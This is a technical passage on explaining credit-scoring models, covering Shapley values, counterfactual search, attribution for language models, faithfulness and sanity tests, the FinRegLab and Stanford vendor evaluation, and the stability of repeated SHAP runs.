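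*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives a purely mathematical example of the same reversal. The model is x₁ − x₂², and the person has x₂ = 4. The Shapley value of x₂ is −3 if other people's values of x₂ are spread evenly between 2 and 5, but +12 if they are spread evenly between 2 and 8. In both cases, a small increase in x₂ lowers this person's score at the same rate.

A lender usually compares the applicant with a set of past applicants. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that each feature's share is then the average of its shares against the individual references. If half the references are like the first row and half like the second, debt gets 10 points and missed payments 35, measured from an average risk of 15%. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that there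 may be no actual case with the average output, in which case the applicant is measured against a risk that no one in the set had.

Changing the reference to suit the question helps a little. If the lender compares a refused applicant with people it narrowly approved, the shares at least concern the gap the applicant has to close, but the applicant still cannot learn from them how to close it. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) argues that Shapley values do not normally suggest changes because the choice of reference is arbitrary and a share does not indicate in which direction to move an input.

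### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual explanation answers the applicant's question directly, by finding an application that the model would approve and that differs as little as possible from the real one. As an optimisation problem, with x as the real application and z as the altered one, the search must

minimise d(x, z), subject to f(z) ≤ 35% and z being a change the applicant could make

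The distance d measures how large the change is. A common choice is to divide the change in each input by that input's typical spread, then add up the results. Without the division, a €1,000 change in debt would count a thousand times as much as one missed payment.

That scaling can determine which change the search reports. Suppose the search can change an input only by setting it to its reference value. Reducing the debt by €12,000 brings the risk to 30%, and removing the two missed payments brings it to 20%, so either change is enough. If the typical spread is €4,000 for debt and one for missed payments, the distances are 3 and 2, and the search reports the missed payments. If the typical spread of debt is €12,000, the distances are 1 and 2, and the search reports the debt, although both explanations are true of the model.

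Whoever sets up the search also has to decide which inputs may change and how. Nobody can undo a missed payment, so a counterfactual with no missed payments is useless for recourse, although it may matter to someone who wants to contest a wrong entry in their record. Age can only increase, and using savings to repay a debt changes two inputs together. A search that ignores these limits may recommend changes that a person cannot make, such as lowering their age.

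Since several answers can be valid, a lender could report a few that change different inputs and let applicants choose one they can manage. Guaranteeing that a change is the smallest possible is harder. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes how exact solvers can guarantee that an answer is the best one, but warns that large problems may take too long. A quicker, approximate search may return a debt repayment of €12,000 when €9,000 would be enough. The statement "you would have got the loan with €12,000 less debt" would still be correct, but an applicant could mistake €12,000 for the minimum.

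*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) argues that counterfactuals have a clear meaning and that many feature attributions lack one. Attribution methods are all said to measure which inputs were "important", but their results differ too much for them all to be measuring the same thing. A counterfactual states only what would have had to change for one applicant to get a different decision. It does not rank the inputs, and the same change might not help another applicant.

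### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

The subtraction failed on an invented table, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a similar failure affects a whole class of attribution methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks, moves the input gradually from a reference to its real value and adds up the model's responses along the way.

Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method's shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the references, which is the efficiency property. With a linear method, if the model is a sum of functions that each take one input, each input's share depends only on its own function, so debt's share depends only on the debt function.

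The setting must also meet two conditions. First, the input must be able to vary around the applicant's value, and at least some references must lie outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with a wide choice of behaviour further away. Neural networks of ordinary size meet the second condition, but linear models do not.

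The proof uses two models whose only input is debt. Both give a risk of 50% at the applicant's debt of €18,000, and both average 30% over the reference applicants. By completeness, every such method must give debt a share of 20 points in both models. But near €18,000, each extra €1,000 of debt raises the risk by a point in one model and lowers it by a point in the other. The curves also differ at debt levels far from €18,000, in a way that keeps the averages equal. Someone who sees only "+20" therefore cannot tell which model they have.

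The statement that such methods are "no better than random guessing" refers to a test of this kind. A user sees the attributions and has to decide between two claims about the model, such as "more debt raises this applicant's risk" and "more debt lowers it". Specificity is the probability of keeping the first claim when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models in the class. The theorem states that, for any test based only on the attributions,

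specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and always rejecting the first claim achieves 0 and 1, respectively. No rule for interpreting attributions can do better than this trade-off. The same limit applies to testing whether the output responds to an input at all, so a share of zero does not prove that the input has no effect on the output.

This result describes the worst case, so it does not mean that SHAP returns random numbers. A user who knows more about the model, such as that it is linear, can do better. But the average case can still be poor. For a family of simple curves with one input, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the attribution's sign contradicts the model's local direction between 25% and 50% of the time. Their experiments with small neural networks, including some trained on credit approvals, mostly agreed with the theory.

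Boosted trees do not strictly meet the second condition, because their output moves in steps and the theorem assumes models that can also follow sloping lines. The theorem's conclusion is still a concern for them, since a large set of trees can approximate almost any curve and the same construction works with steps.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly. To find out whether debt matters for this applicant, the lender changes the debt, leaves everything else alone and looks at the output. For a model whose output cannot change faster than a known rate L, they show that n random tests within a range δ never report an effect that isn't there, and find a real one of size ε with a probability of at least

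1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 22 tests are enough for a 90% chance. The number grows quickly when several inputs may matter jointly, and one of their examples with ten inputs needs about 20,000 evaluations. With in-house boosted trees, the lender doesn't need random tests for a single input, because the output can change only at the trees' thresholds. Trying one value between each pair of neighbouring thresholds covers every possible result.

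In *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino (2026) also suggest moving from attributions to structured "what if" tests. They give a different reason, which is that correlated inputs distort the rankings that SHAP and LIME produce.

### The objection from logic

Another line of criticism draws on logic-based explanation, which identifies the inputs that guarantee a decision. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at the applicant's values keeps the output the same, whatever values the other inputs take. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any input were removed. Irrelevant inputs can take any value without affecting the guarantee.

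*Explainability is Not a Game* applies this idea to a college's model for predicting how many extracurricular activities its students take up. The model predicts 1 for every honours student. Among the other students, it predicts 4 for arts students from rural homes, 7 for arts students from urban homes and 0 for everyone else. For an honours student in the sciences from an urban home, only honours status is relevant, because it determines the prediction by itself. Yet Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, calculate a SHAP score of exactly 0 for honours status, 0.08 for the urban home and −0.5 for the field of study.

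The zero arises because positive and negative contributions cancel. Honours status lowers the expected number of activities from 1.42 to 1 when it comes first, but raises it from 0.5 to 1 when it comes after the field of study. Exact cancellation requires a coincidence among the model's outputs, but *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) shows how to construct any number of such models. Near-cancellation is enough to put a relevant input at the bottom of the list.

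One defence of the Shapley value is that it explains something different, namely why this person's output differs from the average. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* phrases this question as "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?" The student's scores add up to −0.42, which is the prediction of 1 minus the average of 1.42. Knowing that a student is in the sciences does lower the expected prediction, because all the high predictions are for arts students. The scores correctly account for the difference from the average, but they mislead a reader who wants to know what determined the prediction or what would change it. A list headed "most important factors" encourages readers to interpret the scores that way.

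Critics such as Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but change v(S) to 1 if the inputs in S guarantee the decision and 0 otherwise. In the lending example, high debt and two missed payments guarantee a refusal only together, so each gets ½. The equal scores reflect that removing either problem would have led to approval, which the original shares of 20 and 30 points do not show. But the new scores no longer show how many percentage points each input added.

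The choice between the two definitions matters in practice. Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five inputs under each on a scale from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (identical). For boosted trees, the averages on three datasets lay between 0.05 and 0.43. The comparison doesn't show which definition a lender should use. On those datasets, their tool, nuSHAP, took 2 to 5 seconds per case, while SHAP took 7 to 28. But they ran SHAP's general-purpose estimators, which are much slower than the exact method for trees. For complex models, nuSHAP checks sufficiency only on a sample of applications, so its guarantee covers only that sample.

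A developer looking for faults can use imperfect scores. If SHAP ranks a suspicious field near the top, the developer investigates it and loses an hour if it was a false alarm. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* takes this pragmatic view but adds that nobody should use a method that does more harm than good. Imperfect scores are harder to justify in a letter refusing a loan, because the applicant cannot investigate them and the lender is stating its reasons as fact.

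### Applying attribution to a language model

Attribution can be applied to generative models, although people often say it cannot. Bordt and colleagues define an explanation method as a calculation on a function that turns inputs into numbers, and a language model fits that definition once someone has chosen the inputs and the number. AlMarri and colleagues, for example, chose the loan facts as the inputs and the probability of repayment as the number. Both choices are harder when the material consists of letters and bank statements.

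A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A loan file with 5,000 tokens has 2^5,000 coalitions, and a separate share for each token would be useless to a loan officer. Grouping the tokens into twelve documents reduces the number of coalitions to 4,096 but makes the explanation coarser. The explanation may identify the bank statement but not the gambling payments on its third page.

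Removing words can also change the text in unintended ways. Deleting "never" from "the applicant has never missed a payment" reverses its meaning. Other deletions leave fragments unlike the model's usual input, and its output may then reflect the damage to the text more than the missing information. Leaving out a whole letter is safer, because some real files have no letter. A sentence can also be replaced with a neutral one, but the replacement then acts as a reference, with the same consequences as for Shapley values.

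Shapley values handle duplicated evidence better than simple deletion does. Suppose a payslip and a bank statement both show the applicant's salary. The model approves with a probability of 80% if it has either document or both, and 20% if it has neither. Removing either document alone leaves the probability unchanged, which suggests that neither mattered, but each has a Shapley value of 30 percentage points.

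Then there is the output. A model that replies with one word has an obvious score, the probability of "deny". A long reply has no single score, but the model assigns a probability to each token in turn, and their logarithms add up to one for the whole reply:

log p(reply | file) = Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | file, earlier tokens)

A lender can measure a document's influence on a model's reply by removing the document and calculating how much less likely the same reply becomes. This drop depends on the reply's wording as well as the decision. If the reply quotes the applicant's letter, removing the letter makes the quotation very unlikely, even if the model would still refuse the loan. To explain the decision, the lender should score only the words that state it, for instance by comparing the probabilities of "approve" and "deny" at that point.

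Many models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before answering. If the lender alters the file but keeps this passage fixed, the answer may barely change because the passage already contains it, and the file would appear to have had almost no influence. The lender can avoid this by having the model reason again about each altered file, but each test then requires a full run, and the results include random variation between runs.

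Attention weights look like a way around all this work, because the model computes them anyway. Atakishiyev and colleagues give the standard formula:

Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For each token, the model compares a query (a row of Q, of length d) with the keys of other tokens (the rows of K). The softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to 1. The output Z is the weighted average of the tokens' values (the rows of V). A plot of the weights can suggest that the model relied on the missed payments.

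A large weight also does not guarantee a large influence, because the formula multiplies each weight by a value. A weight of 0.9 on a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a value of 5 contributes 0.5. A large model repeats this calculation in many parallel units and successive layers, and after the first few layers, the information at the position of "missed" comes partly from other words. Attention weights accurately describe one step in the computation, but they are at best clues to the reasons for a refusal, which the lender can check by altering the file.

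The attribution methods a lender can use depend on its access to the model. If the weights are downloadable, methods such as Integrated Gradients can score every token of the file for any chosen word of the reply, without deleting anything. These methods are complete and linear, so by the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, their scores may not predict what a change to the file would do. Deletion tests can trace a particular sentence of the reply to the documents that made it more likely. Neither approach produces a single set of reasons for a whole letter, and a high score for a document does not mean that the model understood it correctly.

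If a supplier's interface returns only text, the lender can still alter the file and count how often the model refuses the loan, much as Agarwal and colleagues did with mortgage applications. Explaining one applicant's result with 200 sampled combinations of the twelve documents, each run 20 times, takes 4,000 calls, and a refusal rate near 50% from 20 runs still has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Removing one document at a time, again with 20 runs each, takes 240 calls plus 20 for the complete file, but would miss the effect of the salary evidence because it appears in more than one document.

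## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

LIME and SHAP return reasons for every application they receive, and wrong reasons can look as sensible as right ones. Suppose a developer tests an explanation tool on a toy credit model with a single handwritten rule that refuses everyone who applies through a certain broker and approves everyone else. Most of that broker's customers have heavy debts. When the model refuses one of them, the tool picks up this association and gives debt and missed payments as the reasons. A loan officer would find these reasons convincing, but they are false. The model still refuses the application if the developer removes the debts and missed payments, but approves it if the developer changes only the broker.

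This explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Experienced lenders would probably have rated it highly, because they would judge it by what ought to matter in lending. They might have seen the faithful explanation, "refused because of the broker", as a fault in the tool.

### Why there is usually no answer key

The developer knew the explanation was false because they had written the rule, but nobody writes the rules of boosted trees or a language model. A lender can read every threshold in its in-house boosted trees, but somebody still has to condense thousands of end points into a few reasons, and there is no single correct way to do that. In the earlier example with four known outputs, debt's share of the refused applicant's risk was 20, 23 or 30 points, depending on the method.

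Researchers therefore often use a substitute for the true explanation. Two common substitutes are agreement between explanation methods and experts' judgement of whether the reasons make sense. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, calls both circular. Methods can agree because they share a mistake. *TabSHAP* (2026) uses a third substitute. It explains a language model trained on tabular data, and treats the SHAP values of a separate boosted-tree model as a "proxy ground truth". This comparison shows whether the two models appear to have similar reasons. If the language model works differently from the tree model, a correct explanation of it would score badly.

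The remaining option is to test what follows from an explanation. If debt is the main reason for a refusal, changing the debt should change the output.

### Altering the inputs that the explanation names

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes one of the simplest such tests. The tester changes the input that the explanation ranks highest, then separately changes the lowest-ranked one by the same amount. The score is the share of cases in which changing the top input moves the prediction more. A tool could pass this test even if it ranked all the inputs in between in the wrong order. A companion measure checks for omissions by counting the supposedly irrelevant inputs that still shift the prediction when changed.

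In the deletion test, the tester blanks out all the inputs one by one, starting with the one ranked most important, and plots how far the output moves. The insertion test starts from a blank case and restores the inputs in the same order. In both, a faithful ranking should move the output faster than a random order does. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) ran both tests on 30 series of sales figures, and the attributions clearly beat random order. But in the deletion test, the advantage varied widely, with a standard deviation about as large as its average. A method can pass the test overall and still rank the inputs badly for some cases, which is a problem for a lender because each refusal letter is about one applicant.

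Two related measures can give opposite results for the same explanation. "Comprehensiveness" is the drop in the prediction when the tester removes the inputs the explanation ranks highest, and "sufficiency" is the drop when the tester keeps only those inputs. In the application where a payslip and a bank statement both show the salary, the model needs only one of them. If the explanation names the payslip, removing it doesn't change the prediction, so the payslip looks unimportant by comprehensiveness. Keeping the payslip and removing the bank statement doesn't change the prediction either, so by sufficiency the payslip looks like all the model needed.

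A stricter test compares the size of the predicted change with the size of the actual one. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the formula for this measure, called infidelity:

infidelity = average of (φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here I is the alteration to the application x, φ · I is the drop in the output that the explanation predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop. A lower score is better. The applicant from the earlier example has a 60% risk of default, which falls to 30% with the reference debt, to 20% without the missed payments, and to 10% with both changes. The table shows the squared errors of three explanations.

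| Points given to debt and missed payments | Change debt only | Change missed payments only | Change both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP: 20 and 30 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 67 |
| LIME: 23⅓ and 33⅓ | 44 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Effect of each change alone: 30 and 40 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 133 |

Each explanation scores best under some choice of alterations. SHAP scores perfectly when both inputs change, because its shares always add up to the full difference from the reference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods with this property trivially pass a test of whether the shares add up. A lender can therefore learn very little from a faithfulness score unless the supplier lists the alterations used in the test.

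The altered application may also be unlike any real one. If the tester sets missed payments to zero but leaves a record of 90-day arrears on the file, the application describes someone who cannot exist. The training data contained no such case, so a jump in the model's output may have nothing to do with the importance of missed payments. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed depending on which value replaced the deleted inputs.

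*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises several attempts to repair the test. One of them, ROAR, removes the top inputs from all the data and retrains the model, so that it is trained on data with the same gaps. Another, ROAD, avoids retraining by filling the gaps with estimated values. Its developers had found that the shape of the deleted area in an image could itself reveal the answer. Similarly, if only self-employed applicants leave the employer's name empty in a loan file, a blank there reveals that the applicant is self-employed.

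However, results obtained after retraining describe the new model, not the original. If the lender removes missed payments and retrains, the new trees may rely on the loan grade instead. Accuracy may then hardly fall, even if the original model relied heavily on missed payments. ROAR also ranks inputs across the whole dataset, so it cannot check the reasons for one refusal.

A high score is weaker evidence when the method was designed to achieve it. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that directly optimises the insertion and deletion curves. These scores depend on the test's settings, including the values that replace removed inputs, so the evaluation uses two kinds of replacement. A lender could do the same with its own applications, taking replacement values from real applicants who are similar in other respects.

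### Randomising the model

Another kind of test changes the model but keeps the case the same. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced it for neural networks that classify images. A saliency map highlights the pixels that an attribution method identifies as important. The tester replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, either throughout the network or in one layer, and then makes a new map for the same image. If the map barely changes, it probably did not depend on what the network had learned.

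The paper uses a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, as an example. One explanation of this model is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), which show how sensitive the output is to each input. Randomising the weights changes the explanation, so the method passes. But a faulty tool that attached each weight to the wrong input would pass too, because its explanation would also change. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to test explanations, therefore describes a pass as necessary but not sufficient. It recommends repeating the randomisation in case two explanations are similar by chance.

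In the original experiments, many attribution methods produced similar maps after randomisation, which suggested that the maps depended little on the model. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) disputes that conclusion. One of its objections is that the experiments compared attributions without their signs. If a weight changes from +3 to −3, its effect reverses, but an unsigned attribution is 3 both times. The paper also cites experiments in which the same method did well or badly depending on the task and the model. A failed test is therefore a reason to investigate a method, but does not prove that its maps depend little on the model.

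Boosted trees have no layers of weights to randomise, but a lender can run a similar test by shuffling the repayment outcomes among past borrowers, retraining the trees and explaining the same application again. If the explanation tool still ranks income and missed payments first after every shuffle, its ranking probably reflects something other than what the trees learned. The lender cannot run this test on a language model that it can only use through a supplier's interface.

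### Planting a known rule

Testers can also create the correct answers they lack by building a case in which they know the model's rule. A lender can do this most simply by running its explanation tool on the scorecard, where it can calculate the correct attributions by hand. This would expose a badly installed tool, but a scorecard is a simple sum, so passing the test is only weak evidence that the tool works on boosted trees.

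A harder version of the test adds a known rule to the complicated model. Suppose the trees do not use the day of the week, and the lender adds 1 to the raw score of every application that arrives on a Tuesday. If a fifth of the reference applications arrived on a Tuesday, the interventional Shapley value of the weekday for a Tuesday applicant must be exactly 0.8. A different figure points to a fault in the software or a sample that is too small. The test checks only the added rule, so the tool could still describe the rest of the model poorly.

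Researchers more often build the rule into invented data and train a model on it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticises earlier versions of this method for tabular data because many supply only one true ranking for the whole dataset, which does not suit explanations of single decisions.

Katakam, who works at the personal-finance company Credit Karma, built a benchmark in which each record has its own true explanation. Each of its three tasks has 5,000 invented records with 20 inputs each, only five or six of which affect the correct answer. In the linear task, the inputs have fixed weights. The sparse task uses curves and a few products of inputs, and the interaction task relies mainly on products. Katakam trained a neural network on each task and compared five attribution methods, including his new one, AGOP-IxG. The table shows,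 for three of the methods, the share of the five or six most important inputs that each method found. Guessing would find 25% to 30%.

| Method | Linear task | Sparse task | Interaction task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 89.5% | 51.4% | 52.1% |
| SHAP | 80.1% | 51.5% | 47.8% |
| LIME | 91.5% | 42.3% | 36.7% |

No method was best throughout, but AGOP-IxG led on the benchmark's two other measures, which were how accurately a method ranked the inputs and how little credit it gave to irrelevant ones. On the sparse task, AGOP-IxG gave irrelevant inputs 24% of the credit, compared with 41% for SHAP and 62% for LIME. The results on the two harder tasks are the most worrying for a lender, because even the best methods missed nearly half of the most important inputs.

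Some of those apparent errors may be correct, because the answer key describes the rule in the data and the network may have learned something else. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* advises testers to check that the model has learned the intended rule, for example by reporting its accuracy. Katakam's networks classified about 85% of new cases correctly on the two harder tasks but fitted their training data perfectly, even though some of the training answers were deliberately wrong. They must have memorised those answers, possibly by using the irrelevant inputs. An attribution that gave these inputs some credit would then be faithful to the network but still score lower. Katakam scored only the cases that the network classified correctly, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

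The differences between the methods almost disappeared on real data. Katakam applied the ROAR test to data on 30,000 credit-card customers, and all five methods scored between 0.374 and 0.383 (lower is better). LIME, the weakest method on the planted curves and interactions, scored best. AGOP-IxG came third, and last on a second dataset about income. ROAR tests a ranking for the whole dataset, so these results do not contradict the benchmark. But a lender could easily have chosen a different tool depending on which test it used.

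### Predicting what the model will do

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on other inputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In forward simulation, the observer sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees an input, its output and the explanation, and predicts what the model would do if part of the input changed.

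In the broker example, the false explanation of heavy debt and missed payments would help an observer with forward simulation, because the broker's customers tend to have heavy debts. It would fail in counterfactual simulation if the tester reduced an applicant's debt and kept the broker the same. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a view of simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, with people or language models making the predictions. That view is reasonable for counterfactual tests with well-chosen changes, but an explanation can help with forward simulation even if it only names something correlated with the real cause.

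An observer may also predict well without an explanation, so the tester needs a baseline. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* compares observers' predictions before and after they see the explanations. A loan officer, for example, already knows that heavy debts often lead to refusal, so only an improvement over what the officer could predict unaided can count as evidence for the explanation.

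Because tests with people are slow and expensive, researchers often use language models as the observers. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that these simulators can predict the answer without using the explanation. They tested simulators on text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's profession from a short biography. On several datasets, the simulators matched the classifier's output more than 70% of the time when given only the task description and the class names.

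That figure is more striking because the test cases were chosen so that the classifier was right in only half of them. A simulator that always gave the correct answer would therefore have matched it only 50% of the time. To reach 70%, a simulator had to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without having seen any of its predictions. Apparently the two models make mistakes on many of the same texts.

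Explanations did little to help the simulators predict the classifier's output. Three of the four simulators improved slightly on average, most clearly with explanations based on the classifier's internal activity. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one explanation method associated dentists with "teeth" and "D.D.S.", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the profession. Both methods had the same average score, 0.712. The clearest gains came on a harder task, distinguishing similar emotions such as anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues do not claim that the simulators ignored the explanations altogether. The simulators were also fairly small models.

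Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0" is meant to make the simulator work out what each label means, but Poché and colleagues showed that it creates another shortcut. They added a dummy explanation that only named the predicted class, for example by telling the simulator that Class_0 goes with "surgeon". This explanation beat every real method based on internal concepts, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. In lending, an equivalent explanation would be "this applicant is a poor credit risk".

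They recommend including such a dummy in every test with hidden labels, using several simulators, and choosing more cases in which the model makes mistakes. A lender could follow the last recommendation by testing its loan officers on applications where the model's decision surprised them. The choice of simulator can reverse the result. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from language models trained to explain themselves helped weak simulators and misled strong ones.

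### The FinRegLab and Stanford evaluation

Most of these experiments used images, short texts or invented data. Researchers at Stanford and FinRegLab, an American non-profit research centre, tested commercial explanation tools on real credit records. Their study first appeared in 2022, and the figures here come from the July 2023 update, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023). Seven vendors took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers also included open-source versions of SHAP and LIME. The researchers, not the vendors, scored the tools, which is important because a supplier with an interest in the outcome can make a model's explanations look innocent.

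Four models used credit-bureau records of Americans who had applied for a credit card in late 2011 or early 2012 to predict serious default within two years. A logistic regression and a small neural network each used 44 inputs, while a boosted-tree model and a larger neural network used all 652 available inputs. The boosted trees were the most accurate. They ranked a borrower who defaulted as riskier than one who did not 87% of the time, compared with 82% for the logistic regression.

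For the test of refusal reasons, the researchers selected 3,000 applicants whose risk of default was above 10% according to the boosted trees. Each tool had to identify four inputs that drove each refusal. Nine tools were entered, five from vendors and four open-source. Four of the nine selected the inputs with the largest positive SHAP values, which are the inputs that raised the applicant's risk most. Two used SHAP values but ignored their sign, and three used LIME.

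Blattner and colleagues had no true explanation to compare against, so they measured faithfulness, which they call fidelity, in two ways. In the neighbour test, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named inputs and checked whether the model would accept that person. If the model often accepted these neighbours, something other than the four inputs must have mattered. In the alteration test, they improved the four inputs and recalculated the risk. They repeated both tests with four inputs chosen at random.

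| | Positive SHAP values | LIME | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Boosted trees and larger neural network** | | | |
| Neighbours the model would accept | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Average change in risk after improving the four inputs | −4 points | +1 point | 0 |
| Refused applicants the model would then accept | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| **Logistic regression** | | | |
| Neighbours the model would accept | 9% | 18% | 27% |
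| Average change in risk after improving the four inputs | −7 points | −12 points | +1 point |
| Refused applicants the model would then accept | 9% | 16% | 2% |

On the two complex models, LIME did little better than chance. On average, improving the inputs it named slightly raised the predicted risk, so a lender that cited those inputs in refusal letters would often have given applicants the wrong reasons. The four entries based on positive SHAP values did much better. Those that ignored the sign did worse, with up to 24% of neighbours accepted. This is unsurprising, since a tool that ignores the sign can list something that counted in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal.

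On the logistic regression, SHAP did better than LIME on the neighbour test. LIME did better on the alteration test, perhaps because it assumes that the model is roughly linear and this one nearly is. The same study can therefore support either method, depending on the model and the test.

Correlated inputs explain much of the gap between 4% and 13% in the SHAP column. Real people who share four bad entries on their credit record usually share many others, so the model refuses them too. In the alteration test, only the four named inputs improve, and the other 648 still count against the applicant. For example, a model with hundreds of inputs may have separate columns for mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late, and improving one doesn't change the others.

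This also makes the neighbour test easier to pass than it looks, because a tool could do well by naming an input closely correlated with the one that actually drives the model's output. Blattner and colleagues therefore repeated the alteration test with the inputs most closely correlated with those each tool had named. On the complex models, altering the inputs chosen by positive SHAP values always lowered the risk more than altering their correlates. For the inputs chosen by LIME, this was true in only 56% of comparisons.

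The researchers measured consistency by counting how many of the four reasons two tools had in common for the same applicant. On the logistic regression, pairs of tools using positive SHAP values shared an average of 2.4, and pairs using LIME shared 1.1. On the complex models, these averages fell to 1.8 and 0.3. Grouping the inputs into 14 broader categories, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, raised them to 2.3 and 1.5. Blattner and colleagues see this as encouraging because many of the disagreements were between closely related inputs. But the unreliable LIME entries gained most from the grouping, and broad categories produce some matches by chance, so agreement on "delinquency" is weak evidence that either tool is right.

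Faithful reasons were also poor advice on how to get accepted. In a separate task, the researchers asked vendors for changes that would get each applicant accepted within a year. For the logistic regression, the suggestions worked for 80% of applicants on average and required about eight changes each. For the boosted trees, they worked for 36% and required an average of 62 changes. One tool's suggestions worked for 98% of applicants, but only by proposing 235 changes for each. For about a third of applicants, the suggested changes did not overlap at all with the reasons the same tool had given for the refusal.

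The fairness part of the study compared Black and Hispanic applicants with white applicants. The researchers had to estimate applicants' race or ethnicity from their names and locations. They used the adverse impact ratio, which is the minority group's acceptance rate divided by the majority's. Many American lenders treat 0.8 as a benchmark. The ratio was 0.66 for the logistic regression, 0.73 for the boosted trees and 0.81 for the larger neural network, so a simple model was not necessarily fairer. But the ranking depends on the measure, since the gap between the groups' average predicted risk was smaller under the logistic regression (10 points) than under the boosted trees (12 points).

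Several tools could identify inputs that contributed to these gaps. The researchers tested this by reweighting the applicants so that both groups had the same distribution of an input the tool had named. For SHAP-based tools, this improved the ratio more than doing the same with a random input in 98% of comparisons. The figure was 19% for tools that ignored how much the model used an input. But removing the named inputs generally made the model less accurate and did little to reduce the disparity, so an explanation can correctly locate a disparity and still be a poor guide to fixing it. Automated searches for a fairer model did better, raising the ratio by about 0.10 while lowering accuracy, on the ranking measure above, by about 2.5 percentage points.

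Blattner and colleagues acknowledge that their tests could show that one tool beat another, or beat chance, but not that any tool had found the most important inputs. The credit bureau also required them to hide the names of some inputs from the vendors, so they could not test how well a lender would translate the technical reasons into those on a refusal letter, a step that can introduce its own errors.

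Later research has filled some of the gaps. Katakam's benchmark provides the known answers that the credit records lacked, but only for invented data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* extends alteration tests to groups of models with similar accuracy. When the explanations for two models rank different inputs highest, it checks whether each model is more sensitive to its own top-ranked input. *TabSHAP* applies attributions to a language model, a type of model the FinRegLab study did not include.

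## How the choice of model and method changes the reasons given

A lender that refuses a loan application normally gives the applicant one list of reasons. The lender could get a different list by running the same explanation tool again, switching to another explanation method, or training another model that also refuses the loan. Not all of these differences mean the explanation is faulty. If two runs of the tool on the same model disagree, chance affected at least one of the lists. But two models can refuse the same person for different reasons, and correct explanations of them should then differ.

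### Running the same tool again

Stability is the degree to which reasons stay the same across repeated runs and negligible changes to the input. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from German Credit, a public set of about 1,000 loan records. A neural network refused one applicant with high confidence, and two runs of SHAP on that refusal gave entirely different top-three reasons. One run ranked loan size, existing credit lines and loan length highest, while the other ranked savings, current account status and credit history highest.

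Each run draws a new sample of reference records, usually 100 in these experiments. The example is extreme, since the leading reason on German Credit stayed first in 96% to 97% of runs. But on Give Me Some Credit, a set of 45,000 loan records, the leading reason for the same type of network differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. Choosing the sample more carefully reduced this to 32.0%.

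A lender that checks only how far the attributions move could miss changes in the top reasons. If two inputs have shares of 5.1 and 5.0 points, a shift of 0.2 points is enough to swap their order. Hwang and colleagues compared both kinds of change with randomised benchmarks. The overall distance between two runs almost never exceeded its benchmark, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the change in the top three reasons exceeded its benchmark in up to 49% of comparisons. Even high-confidence predictions did not always have stable reasons.

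One popular remedy is to condense the reference records into a few typical profiles. The runs then agree with each other, but on Give Me Some Credit, between 78% and 90% of the resulting top-three lists differed from those based on all the training records by more than the benchmark. Fixing the random seed also makes the tool repeat the same list, but that list still depends on which 100 records the tool drew. A larger sample helps but takes longer, and one run for 9,000 applicants already took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. With boosted trees, the lender can use the exact method and a fixed set of references, which returns the same shares every time.

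### Small changes to the application

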